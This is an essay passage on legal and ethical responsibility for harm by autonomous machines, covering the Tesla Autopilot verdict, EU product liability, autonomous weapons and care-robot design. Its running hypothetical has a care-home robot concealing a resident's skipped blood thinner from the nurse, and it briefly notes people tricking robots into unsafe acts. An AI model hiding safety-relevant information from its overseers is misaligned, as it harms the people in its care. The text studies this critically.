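Baum and colleagues would reject the fourth requirement too, since they share Kiener's view that one person's responsibility doesn't shrink when others are also responsible. If they are right, the nurse, the manager and the supplier could each be fully answerable to the family, with no shares to add up. But courts do have to divide money, and a family that needs €300,000 for the resident's care can't collect that sum from each of them.

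## Who is liable under the law?

If the resident's family goes to court over her stroke, a judge has to decide who pays the €300,000 for her care, whether or not anyone deserves blame. The family would probably rely on negligence, product liability or both. A prosecutor could separately consider criminal charges.

A person or company is liable for negligence if it had a duty to take care, did less than a reasonable person would have done, and caused harm as a result. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a test of how much care is enough. Someone is negligent for leaving out a precaution if

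cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the harm.

Suppose a monthly check of what the robot has learned costs €1,000 a year and lowers the yearly chance of a stroke that would cause €300,000 in harm by one percentage point. The check prevents €3,000 of harm a year on average, more than it costs, so a supplier that skipped it was negligent by Hand's test. Judges rarely do this calculation explicitly because they seldom know the probability.

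Under strict product liability, a manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defect in its product, even if it took all reasonable care. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

Criminal law usually requires greater fault and stronger proof than civil law, because it punishes people. A prosecutor generally has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that someone intended the harm, knowingly took an unjustified risk or, for some offences, was grossly careless. An engineer who overlooked one test would rarely be criminally liable.

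Two reasons for strict liability apply even when nobody is to blame, though it can seem unfair to a careful manufacturer. First, the manufacturer can spread the cost of a stroke, which the resident would otherwise bear. If it has 1,000 robots in use and one of them does €300,000 of harm each year, it can cover the cost by charging €300 a year more for each robot. Second, liability gives the manufacturer a reason to make the robots safer wherever that is cheaper than paying for the harm.

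### A dropped phone in Key Largo

The best-known verdict on harm by a partly automated machine is *Benavides v. Tesla*. The US District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out the undisputed facts in its *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S near his home in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot was a Level 2 system, so McGee still had the duties of a driver. It limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that kind of road, but he overrode the limit by pressing the accelerator and reached 62.

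He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it neither braked nor sounded a warning. About a minute earlier, the dashboard had shown a message that cruise control would not brake while McGee was overriding it. The next alert came 1.65 seconds before impact, when Autopilot switched itself off.

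McGee admitted that watching the road was his job and that he would have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away if he had looked up. But he testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. In the three months he owned the car, Autopilot had recorded 23 "strikeouts" against him for inattention. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and resuming Autopilot. Tesla had recorded this misuse but had not significantly restricted his use of Autopilot.

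### Was the car defective?

The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), written in support of Tesla, describes the two tests Florida courts use for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it. Under both tests, jurors have to judge a 2019 car by what engineers knew that year.

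The plaintiffs said the car lacked three features: a block on using Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, a camera to check that the driver was watching the road, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. Tesla's manual warned drivers to use Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, only on highways and roads with limited access, but the car let them switch it on elsewhere. The car checked that drivers were paying attention by measuring the force of their hands on the wheel. McGee had a hand on the wheel while he looked for his phone.

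Tesla (2025) argued in a post-trial motion that no car in the world in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that McGee alone had caused it. The argument is persuasive about the braking, because the car detected the stop sign about 61 metres ahead, a distance it would cover in 2.2 seconds at 62 miles per hour, and McGee was pressing the accelerator. It is less persuasive about the other two features, which might have prevented McGee from relying on Autopilot there. The judge noted evidence that several other manufacturers restricted such systems to suitable roads.

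Tesla's strongest argument is about causation. The plaintiffs' experts accepted that McGee could have dropped his phone and crashed without Autopilot, as other drivers at that junction had. The plaintiffs had to persuade the jury that the system made him more careless than he would have been without it. His history of strikeouts helps their case because it shows that he kept relying on the system after it had repeatedly detected that he wasn't paying attention.

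In an internal Tesla survey, nearly 7% of respondents thought the name "Autopilot" meant that the car could drive itself. This is weak evidence for the plaintiffs under the consumer-expectations test, since more than nine in ten respondents didn't think so. But it helps them under the risk-utility test, because if 7% of drivers misunderstand the name, a company that sells 100,000 cars can expect 7,000 of them to be driven by people with the wrong idea.

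### Where the $243 million comes from

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It was the first federal jury verdict on a fatal Autopilot crash, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict*, by the law firm Hanson Bridgett, gives the compensation before it was reduced according to the jury's percentages.

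| | Jury's full figure | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for Benavides's death | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Compensation for Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | $329 million | $242.6 million |

McGee's 67% of the compensation came to about $86 million, but he had already settled with the victims and wasn't a defendant.

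Punitive damages are meant to punish and deter. To award them, the jury had to find clear and convincing evidence that Tesla had acted with intentional misconduct or gross negligence, not just that there was a defect. The punitive award was therefore much closer to a finding of blame than the $42.6 million in compensation.

Tesla could have paid far less. The plaintiffs' lawyers had offered to settle for $60 million, and Tesla refused, as Fortune (2025) reported.

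If McGee had been the one injured and was found 67% at fault, he would have recovered nothing in most US states, even if the jury agreed that the car was defective. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers themselves.

### The appeal

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, ruling that the evidence more than supported it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. On 9 July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the judgment, or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The court does not appear to have ruled as of early December 2026.

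The states rely on a Florida statute that caps punitive damages at three times compensation. Measured against the full $129 million that the jury calculated, the $200 million is well under the cap. Measured against Tesla's own share, as Tesla and the states want, it is nearly five times as much. Tesla also argued to the trial judge that the US Constitution limits punitive damages in this case to no more than its share of the compensation. If the finding on liability survives, these are roughly the possible totals:

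| Punitive damages | Tesla pays |
|---|---|
| As the jury awarded | $243 million |
| Three times Tesla's share of compensation | $170 million |
| Equal to Tesla's share of compensation | $85 million |
| None | $43 million |

Tesla has a serious case against punitive damages. It argues that Florida law allows them only for recklessness comparable to manslaughter, and that a Florida appeals court refused to allow them against Tesla on very similar evidence in *Banner* (2025).

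Tesla and its supporters also warn that manufacturers will abandon safety features if they have to pay whenever a reckless driver misuses one. An unpredictable nine-figure penalty could well have that effect. But the plaintiffs objected to how easily people could misuse Tesla's driver assistance, not to Tesla's selling it, and a company can respond to that by restricting the feature instead of dropping it.

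The case also shows how much depends on who holds the evidence. Tesla told the plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist, but an outside expert recovered it. The trial judge sanctioned the company in October 2025 for "willful" violations, Electrek reports. A care-home resident's daughter would have even less chance than these plaintiffs of finding out by herself what a robot had recorded.

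### When nobody is driving

A jury can assign two-thirds of the fault to a driver only if the car has one. As cars take over more of the driving, some lawmakers have started to move legal duties from the person in the car to a company.

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* does this most explicitly. Regulators can authorise a vehicle only if it has a feature that is designed to drive it autonomously and can do so "safely and legally". McGee's car would have failed this test. Each authorised vehicle has an "authorised self-driving entity", a company that is responsible for how the vehicle drives. The person at the controls while the feature is on is the "user-in-charge", who is generally not criminally liable for how the vehicle drives itself.

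The protection can continue briefly after she takes back control. If the car has already put her in a bad position, she is protected from prosecution for what follows as long as she drives as well as a careful and competent driver could in the circumstances. The Act excludes the driver's condition and qualifications from "the way in which a vehicle is driven", so the protection doesn't cover being drunk. She also has to take over when the car issues a proper request, and loses her immunity if she doesn't do so within the time allowed.

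Under a 2018 law in Britain, the vehicle's insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. Injured people would therefore not have to work out which company was at fault before receiving any money. The law firm Shoosmiths describes the 2024 Act as building on that arrangement. Most of the new regime is not yet in operation, and according to Carrilho, the government is aiming for full implementation in 2027.

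California's traffic rules were slow to adapt to driverless taxis, which have operated in the state for years. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn but had no driver to ticket. Since July 2026, under a law passed in 2024, officers can instead issue a notice of noncompliance to the company, which must pass it on to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. Unlike an ordinary traffic fine, the notice matters mainly because the department can suspend a company's permit, as it did to the robotaxi company Cruise in 2023.

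That case also shows that criminal liability is likely to arise where prosecutors can prove a person's fault. A human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran into her and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report that left out the dragging, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Prosecutors could prove what people at the company had known and concealed, but it would have been much harder to prove that anyone there had a guilty state of mind about the manoeuvre itself. In the Tempe crash, too, prosecutors charged the operator, whose inattention they could show, and not Uber.

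China's Civil Code makes producers liable for harm caused by defective products and lets an injured person claim from either the producer or the seller. These rules would also cover robots. In 2022, the city of Shenzhen adopted specific rules for automated cars. If an automated car with a driver is at fault in an accident, the driver is liable. If the car has no driver, its owner or manager pays, and can then recover the money from the manufacturer if a defect caused the accident. A 2021 draft revision of the national road traffic law proposed dividing responsibility between the driver and the developer of the driving system, but did not specify each one's share.

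Shenzhen's rule, like Britain's insurance scheme, helps victims by having someone easy to find pay them first. Parties who can afford experts then argue about the software afterwards. If a care home's robot injured someone, the home would be the obvious one to pay, but neither set of rules applies to robots indoors.

### Europe's new product rules

In the European Union, the most important change for all kinds of robots is the revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Earlier products remain under the 1985 directive, so for years two identical robots could fall under different rules.

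The new directive treats software as a product, whether it comes inside a robot or separately. A company that supplies the robot's AI model can therefore be liable alongside the company that built the body. When judges decide whether a product is defective, they have to consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after it is sold.

This matters because, under the older directive, manufacturers can escape liability if the defect probably didn't exist when they put the product into circulation. The care-home robot's manufacturer could argue that the robot was safe on delivery and learned on the ward to keep secrets. Under the new directive, a manufacturer can't use that defence if the defect comes from software, updates or a lack of necessary safety updates within its control. The new directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour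 should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

Matthias thought it unjust to hold manufacturers responsible for what a learning machine does, because they can't predict its behavior. European lawmakers have, in effect, treated the decision to sell an unpredictable machine as a reason to make the manufacturer pay compensation. They could do this without refuting Matthias, because a manufacturer can owe compensation without being to blame.

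The directive also lets a court order the company to disclose relevant evidence if an injured person makes a plausible case. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively hard to prove. The company can then try to rebut the presumption.

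A directive takes effect through national law, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass the necessary laws. If a country misses that deadline, a family there can't rely on the directive directly against a private company. The country's courts would have to apply existing national law, interpreting it as far as possible in line with the directive.

A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who sue the users of AI as well as its manufacturers. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to cover claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's carelessness had caused what the system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims that a care home was careless therefore still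 depend on each country's ordinary rules of negligence and contract.

### The resident's claim

Suppose a European care home buys its robot in January 2027 and the resident has her stroke a year later. Her family can claim from the manufacturer under the new rules. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, they can claim from the importer instead, or from another company in the supply chain if there is no importer.

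The family first has to show that the robot was defective. The manufacturer will probably say that the robot did what a competent adult asked it to do. That would be a good defence if the resident had skipped a vitamin. If it was a blood thinner, the family can reply that people who buy a robot for medicine rounds are entitled to expect it to treat a dangerous missed dose differently from a harmless one. They can also argue that the manufacturer should have foreseen that residents would skip tablets and ask the robot to keep it secret.

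Causation could be the harder part. Suppose one missed dose doubles the risk of a stroke that night. Half of the strokes among residents who miss a dose would then have happened anyway. If the nurse would have persuaded this resident to take her tablet 80% of the time, the chance that a report would have prevented the stroke is

0.5 × 0.8 = 40%.

A court that requires the family to show that the defect more likely than not caused the stroke would reject the claim. The directive's presumption might not help, because the family still has to show that a causal link is likely. Suppose instead that the robot had stayed silent for weeks, and the run of missed doses had multiplied her risk by five. Four in five such strokes would then be due to the missed doses, and the probability that the defect caused her stroke would rise to 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. That would meet the court's standard, though courts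 in some EU countries expect more certainty.

If the claim succeeds, the court can reduce the award because the resident was partly at fault. If it holds her a quarter responsible, the family receives €225,000 of the €300,000. Carelessness by the nurse or the manager does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. The manufacturer pays the whole €225,000 and can then try to recover part of it from the home under national law. Under the same rule, Tesla would have owed Benavides's family and Angulo all of their compensation, and would have had to pursue McGee for his share.

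The manufacturer can also argue in its defence that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge at the time, although member states may exclude that defence. Or it could argue that the home had changed the robot so much that the home should count as the manufacturer. That argument might well work if the manager had retrained the robot on residents' ratings without the manufacturer's approval, but it would be much weaker if the manufacturer's engineer had set up the training.

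The family could also sue the home for negligence, for example for putting the robot on the medicine round without finding out how it handled secrets. They would have to prove that the home was careless, as in any negligence claim. If both companies are liable for the same harm, the family could claim the full sum from either, but they couldn't collect it twice.

Criminal charges seem unlikely on these facts. They would be more likely if the manager had read reports of earlier missed doses of blood thinners and left the robot on the round to save money.

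### War crimes without a pilot

Compensation is a poor remedy when Sparrow's aircraft bombs surrendering soldiers. Killing them is a war crime, and the International Criminal Court can try only human beings. Prosecutors could charge anyone who deliberately used the aircraft to kill them, including a programmer who built it to ignore surrender. The harder case is an officer who sent it to attack a legitimate target, knowing only that it might go wrong.

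The court's statute generally requires that a defendant meant to cause the result or was aware that it would happen in the ordinary course of events. Knowing that it might happen is usually not enough. Suppose the aircraft attacks surrendering soldiers in 5% of its encounters with them. An officer who knows this and sends it into one such encounter knows only that it might attack unlawfully. If he sends it into 100, the chance of at least one unlawful attack is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. He could then hardly deny knowing that one would happen at some point, but no court has yet tested whether that counts as knowledge of a particular attack.

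Military commanders can also be guilty of crimes that their forces commit if they should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. This rule applies only when a subordinate has committed a crime. A machine can't commit one, so the rule doesn't cover a machine's actions, although it seems a better fit for an unpredictable weapon. The state that used the aircraft would still be responsible under international law and could owe compensation, so the legal gap is in punishing individuals.

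Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. At a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, they failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The legal news service Jurist reports that major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked the mandate. The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers such weapons.

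The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. States will decide whether the text becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework only after it is drafted. The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but the conference needs consensus, not just a large majority, to adopt one.

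A treaty could make it easier to hold the officer liable even if it created no new war crime. Existing law makes it hard to convict him for an attack he didn't intend. A clear duty to test the weapon, limit where it operates and keep someone able to stop it would let prosecutors and military courts identify specific precautions he had failed to take. A voluntary framework could describe the same precautions, but a country could ignore them without breaking the law.

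### Which gaps remain

Strict liability and compulsory insurance can close most of the gap in compensation, at least where the victim can prove what caused the harm and the company can pay. Naming a responsible company before a machine goes into use, as the UK does, also reduces what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call the gap in active responsibility. The engineer and the manager can't each assume that the other is responsible for handling secrets if a regulator has already assigned that duty to one of their employers.

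Civil law does less to satisfy the wish to punish. American punitive damages partly satisfy it by making a company pay more than the harm it caused, but most European countries don't award them. A victim's family there would need a criminal conviction, which is less likely the better the engineers and managers did their jobs. If nobody was seriously at fault, the law should leave the wish to punish unsatisfied.

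The law also does not always produce an explanation. A trial can force a company to reveal how it tested a machine and what it knew, and the Benavides trial put Tesla's internal evidence before a jury. But most cases never reach trial. *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla avoided a jury trial in September 2026 by settling a lawsuit over a fatal 2023 crash in which a car on Autopilot hit a parked fire truck. The robot's manufacturer could likewise pay the resident's daughter in full on condition that she keep the terms secret, and she might never learn why the robot said nothing.

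## What should designers build, and what should they leave to people?

The care home could have avoided the dispute over the resident's stroke by buying a simpler robot that reports every untouched tablet and has no rules about secrets. Philosophers and engineers disagree about whether a robot on a medicine round needs more than that.

### The case for moral machines and the case against

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen thought that many robots would also need a way to work out the right response themselves. As robots work with less supervision, they will meet situations that their engineers didn't foresee and so couldn't write responses for, and in some of these they could hurt or wrong someone. Machines that can work out how to respond are known as artificial moral agents, and Allen and Wallach called them "necessary and, in a weak sense, inevitable".

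In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) examine the reasons supporters give for building such machines and reject all of them. They point out that a machine can work in a morally serious setting without having a moral role. For example, a program called Corti listens to emergency calls and estimates the risk that someone is having a heart attack. Lives depend on it, but the human operator makes the decision. Similarly, a therapy dog can work in a care home without being expected to reason about ethics.

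Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think ordinary safety engineering can stop machines from hurting people. Lawn mowers have guards, lift doors have sensors, and people keep chainsaws out of nurseries. They argue that people can also keep a complex, unpredictable machine where its surprises do no harm, as they do with a program that only plays Go. They think their opponents contradict themselves by saying both that robots need morals because nobody can predict what they will do and that morals will make people trust them. They want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills, and would call the alternative "safe robots".

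Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, reply that safety is not enough in three kinds of case:

- A robot may let harm happen by doing nothing. A safe robot won't push anyone into a river, but it won't pull anyone out either.
- One person's safety may conflict with another's, as when a robot nurse has too little medicine for everyone.
- Safety may conflict with something else that matters. Their example is a patient who refuses medicine, where a robot built only for safety would try to make sure that she took it.

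They add the condition that leaving the judgment to a person must be impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate. A toaster therefore doesn't need ethics, but they think a driverless car in an emergency does.

That condition matters more than the three cases. A care-home robot usually has an hour to spare, so it could copy Corti and pass every refusal to the nurse. But if the resident has asked it not to tell the nurse, passing on the decision overrides her request. A robot that talks to residents and can send messages already has a moral role. Designers can still make the choice in advance by having it report everything, and van Wynsberghe and Robbins could call that a safe robot. It would be one of Moor's implicit ethical agents, with a moral choice built in. The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to, but they still dispute how much of the choice designers should leave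 open until the resident makes her request.

People who build moral machines are cautious about how much to leave to them. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) collects separate replies from several of them to van Wynsberghe and Robbins. Poulsen wants care robots to adapt to each patient's values, but only within situations that people have defined in advance. Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, who built GenEth, would keep a human in the loop where people disagree about the ethics. Winfield, who built the robots that rescued each other from a hole, regards the work as science and doubts that it is wise to use such machines in the real world.

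### What general-purpose models change

In 2018, giving a robot any moral reasoning took deliberate effort, so a moratorium would mostly have stopped work that few firms were doing. A general-purpose model can now run a robot and discuss confidentiality without anyone having written a rule about it. Sermanet and colleagues recall that in 2009 roboticists dismissed Asimov's laws as unusable because they were in English, which is no longer an obstacle. Designers now also have to decide which moral judgments to stop robots from making.

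This suggests that Wallach and Allen were right about what would happen, but it doesn't show that anyone should rely on the result. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes three obstacles to testing a model's moral competence. The first, the facsimile problem, is that a tester can't easily tell whether a model is reasoning about a case or reproducing patterns from its training data. The second is that moral competence depends on many interacting considerations, including some that aren't moral or shouldn't affect the answer. The third is that a model can answer from several incompatible moral outlooks instead of one stable one. A care home might test a robot on Monday and find that it respects secrets, then get a different answer on Tuesday because a resident phrased her request differently.

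In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that a model's outputs are not its own commitments, even when they contain good moral reasoning. Philosophers who judge agents by what they do will disagree, but the argument is useful to designers even if it is wrong about agency. If the robot says "I promise not to tell", somebody has to make sure that promise is kept, and the robot can't compensate the resident if it breaks its word. The home should therefore let the robot make only promises that the home will take responsibility for.

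Van Wynsberghe and Robbins's advice to restrict the setting is now harder to follow, because companies want general-purpose robots that they can use everywhere. It is still good advice to restrict which decisions the model makes. A model can handle the conversation while a short fixed program outside it determines which missed doses the robot reports, the same arrangement as Arkin's governor. However, the model still has to classify what the resident said, and if it records "I don't want them" as "I forgot", the program will apply the wrong rule even if it works as designed.

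### Who should set the rules

A robot's maker, lawmakers, its owner or its user could decide which values it follows. The best-developed debate about this concerns "ethics settings" for driverless cars, which would let passengers choose how much priority a car gives their safety in an unavoidable crash. In 2017 Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor proposed an "ethical knob" that runs from protecting others, through impartiality, to protecting the passenger.

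Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in the same year that the state should impose one setting on everybody. Their argument is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each person does better by acting selfishly but everyone ends up worse off. These invented figures show a passenger's yearly chance of dying in such a crash, per million:

| Her car's setting | If other cars minimise deaths | If other cars protect their passengers |
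|---|---|---|
| Minimises deaths | 2 | 4 |
| Protects its passengers | 1 | 3 |

Whatever other people choose, each person lowers her own risk by 1 if her car protects her. Since everyone has the same reason to choose this, everyone ends up with a risk of 3, instead of the 2 they would have if every car minimised deaths. Making the death-minimising setting mandatory brings everyone's risk down to 2.

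The argument is sound if the numbers follow this pattern, but nobody has measured them. It also assumes that people will buy the cars, which Bonnefon's surveys give reason to doubt. In 2014, Patrick Lin raised a different objection to personal settings, arguing that manufacturers could use them to shift responsibility to their customers.

If the resident sets the robot to keep quiet about her vitamins, nobody else's risk goes up. There is no prisoner's dilemma, so the main argument for a mandatory setting doesn't apply, and there is more reason to let her choose than there is in a car. The case for letting her choose is weaker if she skips an antibiotic for something infectious, because other residents could catch it, or if she may no longer understand the danger to herself.

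In a sensible division, lawmakers would set the outer limits, such as data protection and duties of care. The maker would guarantee that the robot obeys its rules, the home would set the policy on dangerous drugs, and the resident would decide the rest. But all four parties would then shape the same decision, so if the robot mishandled a secret, each could blame a setting that another had chosen.

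### When to act, ask, refuse or hand over

Besides following or breaking a rule, a robot can ask the person affected, refuse an order, or hand the decision to someone else, though each of these options has drawbacks.

A robot can endanger someone by refusing to act. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins imagine a car that won't start if its driver has been drinking, and a woman who has had a few drinks and needs to escape a violent partner. Formosa and Ryan reply that a car with some moral judgment could at least consider her situation. That is true, but any drunk driver could also try to persuade such a car to start, and Sermanet and colleagues note that people have already tricked commercial robots into unsafe behaviour this way. For a care-home robot, the most useful refusal comes early. When a resident says "promise you won't tell anyone", the robot should decline to promise until she has heard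 what it would have to report.

Handing a question to a person works only if that person can answer it without doing damage, which rules out the nurse. But the robot could ask an outside pharmacist, without naming the resident, whether one missed dose of this drug is dangerous tonight. That separates the medical question, which the pharmacist can answer, from the question of her privacy.

*Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (Haklidir, 2026) offers the only worked-out rule for asking people. It deals with consent that weakens as instructions pass from one robot to another. Suppose a patient agrees to let a robot nurse help with "daily care". The robot nurse asks a pharmacy robot to deliver her medicine, and the pharmacy robot asks a bedside robot to give it to her. Hours later, the bedside robot offers her a pill, though she has never spoken to it and it has no record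 of what she said or what she wanted to avoid. Each robot interpreted its instructions reasonably, but nobody asked her about the pill.

Haklidir scores the risk that an action has drifted away from the consent behind it:

Γ = α × irreversibility + β × time elapsed + γ × length of chain + λ × vagueness.

Each quantity ranges from 0 to 1, and the weights α, β, γ and λ add up to 1. Time is a fraction of the longest time consent stays valid, here 8 hours, and length is a fraction of the longest chain allowed, here 5 steps.

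| | Weight | Giving the pill | Moving a pillow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Time elapsed (3 hours) | 0.2 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Length of chain | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Vagueness of consent | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Score (Γ) | | 0.495 | 0.215 |

With a threshold of 0.45, the robot moves the pillow but has to ask again before it gives the pill. Whatever the total, it must get fresh consent from a person before any action with an irreversibility of 0.7 or more, such as making an incision or throwing away someone's belongings. So a household robot told to "keep the house tidy" would have to list the expired food it planned to throw out and wait for an answer.

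The design also assumes that a robot may not pass consent on unless the person has explicitly allowed it. That is a good default for secrets. Suppose the care-home robot keeps quiet about a missed vitamin but tells the pharmacy robot to put the tablet back into stock. The nurse sees one tablet too many on the stock list and works out that the vitamin was missed, even though no robot has told her.

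The weights and the threshold are illustrations, and nobody has tested the system. Small changes to the numbers can change whether the robot asks for approval. If the bedside robot had brought the same pill immediately, the score would have been 0.42 and it wouldn't have asked. It starts asking when the delay reaches 72 minutes, a cutoff with no medical basis. Lowering the threshold would make it ask more often, but Haklidir warns that people who get too many requests start approving them without thinking. The rule can't detect when a resident agreed because she felt pressured, and it doesn't yet handle someone who changes her mind while the chain is running.

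Haklidir's rule has a larger gap for this case because it scores robots' actions but not their failures to act. Revealing a secret is about as irreversible as an act can be, so a robot that extended the rule to messages would always need the resident's consent before telling the nurse. If she refused, the robot would stay silent, even though she might then have a stroke, which is also irreversible. A consent rule can determine when a robot should stop and ask, but people have to write a separate rule for when it should go ahead over someone's objection.

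### Recording what the robot decided

After a robot acts or fails to act, someone needs to find out why. In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. They argued that investigators would need it to establish responsibility, and that robots were unlikely to win public trust without it.

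Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, turned the idea into a draft standard. The box keeps a timestamped record of what the robot sensed, decided and did. By default it might save movements and short-range sensor readings every two seconds and a camera picture every ten. Data flow only from the robot to the box, so the box can't affect what the robot does. When the memory is full, new records replace the oldest.

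The draft requires the name and contact details of a person responsible for the robot. Most other information is optional, including the robot's decisions and the reasons for them, so a robot could comply while recording little more than the time. That may be reasonable for a first draft that has to cover toys as well as robot nurses, but in a care home the decisions and the reasons for them are the most important things to record.

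*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) uses an invented case, very like the care home's, to show how the box could help. Rose, an elderly woman whose robot reminds her to take her medicine, falls from a chair in her kitchen. A neighbour finds her on the floor while the robot wanders about without having called for help. Investigators interview the witnesses and read the box, which shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the hub that links the sensors in her home. Its own sensors were also producing errors, almost certainly because a cleaner had been wiping it with disinfectant. The robot had repeatedly asked Rose for help with the connection, but she probably didn't understand the problem.

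The investigators then test each cause by asking whether the result would have been different without it. Neither working sensors nor the fall bracelet that Rose had forgotten to put on would have been enough, because the alarm depended on the hub in both cases. They conclude that the robot didn't cause the fall but failed to raise the alarm, and they recommend a backup connection and alerts that go to an engineer instead of the resident. Without the box, the family would probably have blamed the robot for wandering or Rose for forgetting her bracelet.

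The team has since acted out the case with volunteers and a Pepper robot. Winfield (2025), in *Paris conference on Safe and Ethical AI*, reports that two investigators who hadn't seen the script correctly worked out the robot's part from the box and from witnesses who were not always reliable. Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, describe a similar exercise with a worker who wears a powered frame for lifting. These exercises show that the method is workable, but not how much the box contributed, because no second team investigated the same accident without it and the people who staged the accidents had also designed the box.

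A care home would need to change the design in two ways. Aircraft recorders keep about 17 to 25 hours of data and car recorders as little as 30 seconds, which is suitable for crashes. But if the resident had her stroke after weeks of missed doses, a recorder like these would have overwritten nearly all the decisions that led to it. Keeping those decisions would take little storage. Fifty a day at 200 characters each come to under 4 megabytes a year, about as much as two minutes of uncompressed speech. The home could keep its decision records for years and delete the sound within a day.

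The other change is to protect privacy, because the box contains the resident's secret. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), which proposed that the box record the robot's ethical reasoning in the moments before an accident, left open how to keep such data private. If the manager can browse the records, the manager can read what the resident told the robot in confidence. The home could encrypt the box so that only an outside investigator can open it, and only after an incident.

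If a general-purpose model runs the robot, its stated reason may also not be the real one. The box should therefore record the model's version, instructions and exact inputs. An engineer could then rerun the evening with a different tablet, which would give better evidence of the real reason than the model's own explanation.

### Two standards for designers

Different people need to know different things about a robot, and the engineering association IEEE's standard 7001-2021 has separate transparency levels for users, bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers. According to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, there are five levels for each group, from minimally acceptable to stringent, and assessors can measure them objectively. A designer can therefore aim for a higher level for investigators than for bystanders.

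In its drafters' description of the levels for users, the first requires little more than clear documentation with examples. At the third, a user can ask the robot why it just did something, and at the fourth, she can ask what it would do in a given situation. The resident needs the fourth, because by the time she can ask "Why did you tell the nurse?", the nurse already knows. If she can ask "What would you do if I'd skipped a tablet?", she can decide whether to say any more. Most robots would probably need some tact to avoid treating that question as an admission that she had skipped one.

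Transparency has drawbacks too. If the nurse can ask the robot to explain everything it did that evening, she can learn the secret from its answer. Residents may also learn which words trigger a report and avoid them. And the standard measures how open a robot is about its actions, not whether those actions are decent, so a robot that openly breaks every confidence could score well.

BS 8611, a British standard first published in 2016, gives designers guidance on assessing a robot's ethical risks before anyone builds it. Winfield and colleagues describe it as probably the world's first explicitly ethical standard for robots. The 2016 edition lists 20 ethical hazards in four groups: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. The hazards include deception, loss of trust, addiction and breaches of confidentiality. For each hazard, the designer considers who could be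 harmed, reduces the risk, and checks that the measure works.

A robot may deceive a resident if she comes to think of it as a friend who would never repeat what she tells it. The designer can have the robot explain what it will report before she confides in it, then check whether residents understood by asking them a week later what the robot would tell the nurse. If a third of them answer wrongly, the measure has failed, even if the robot stated the rule correctly every time.

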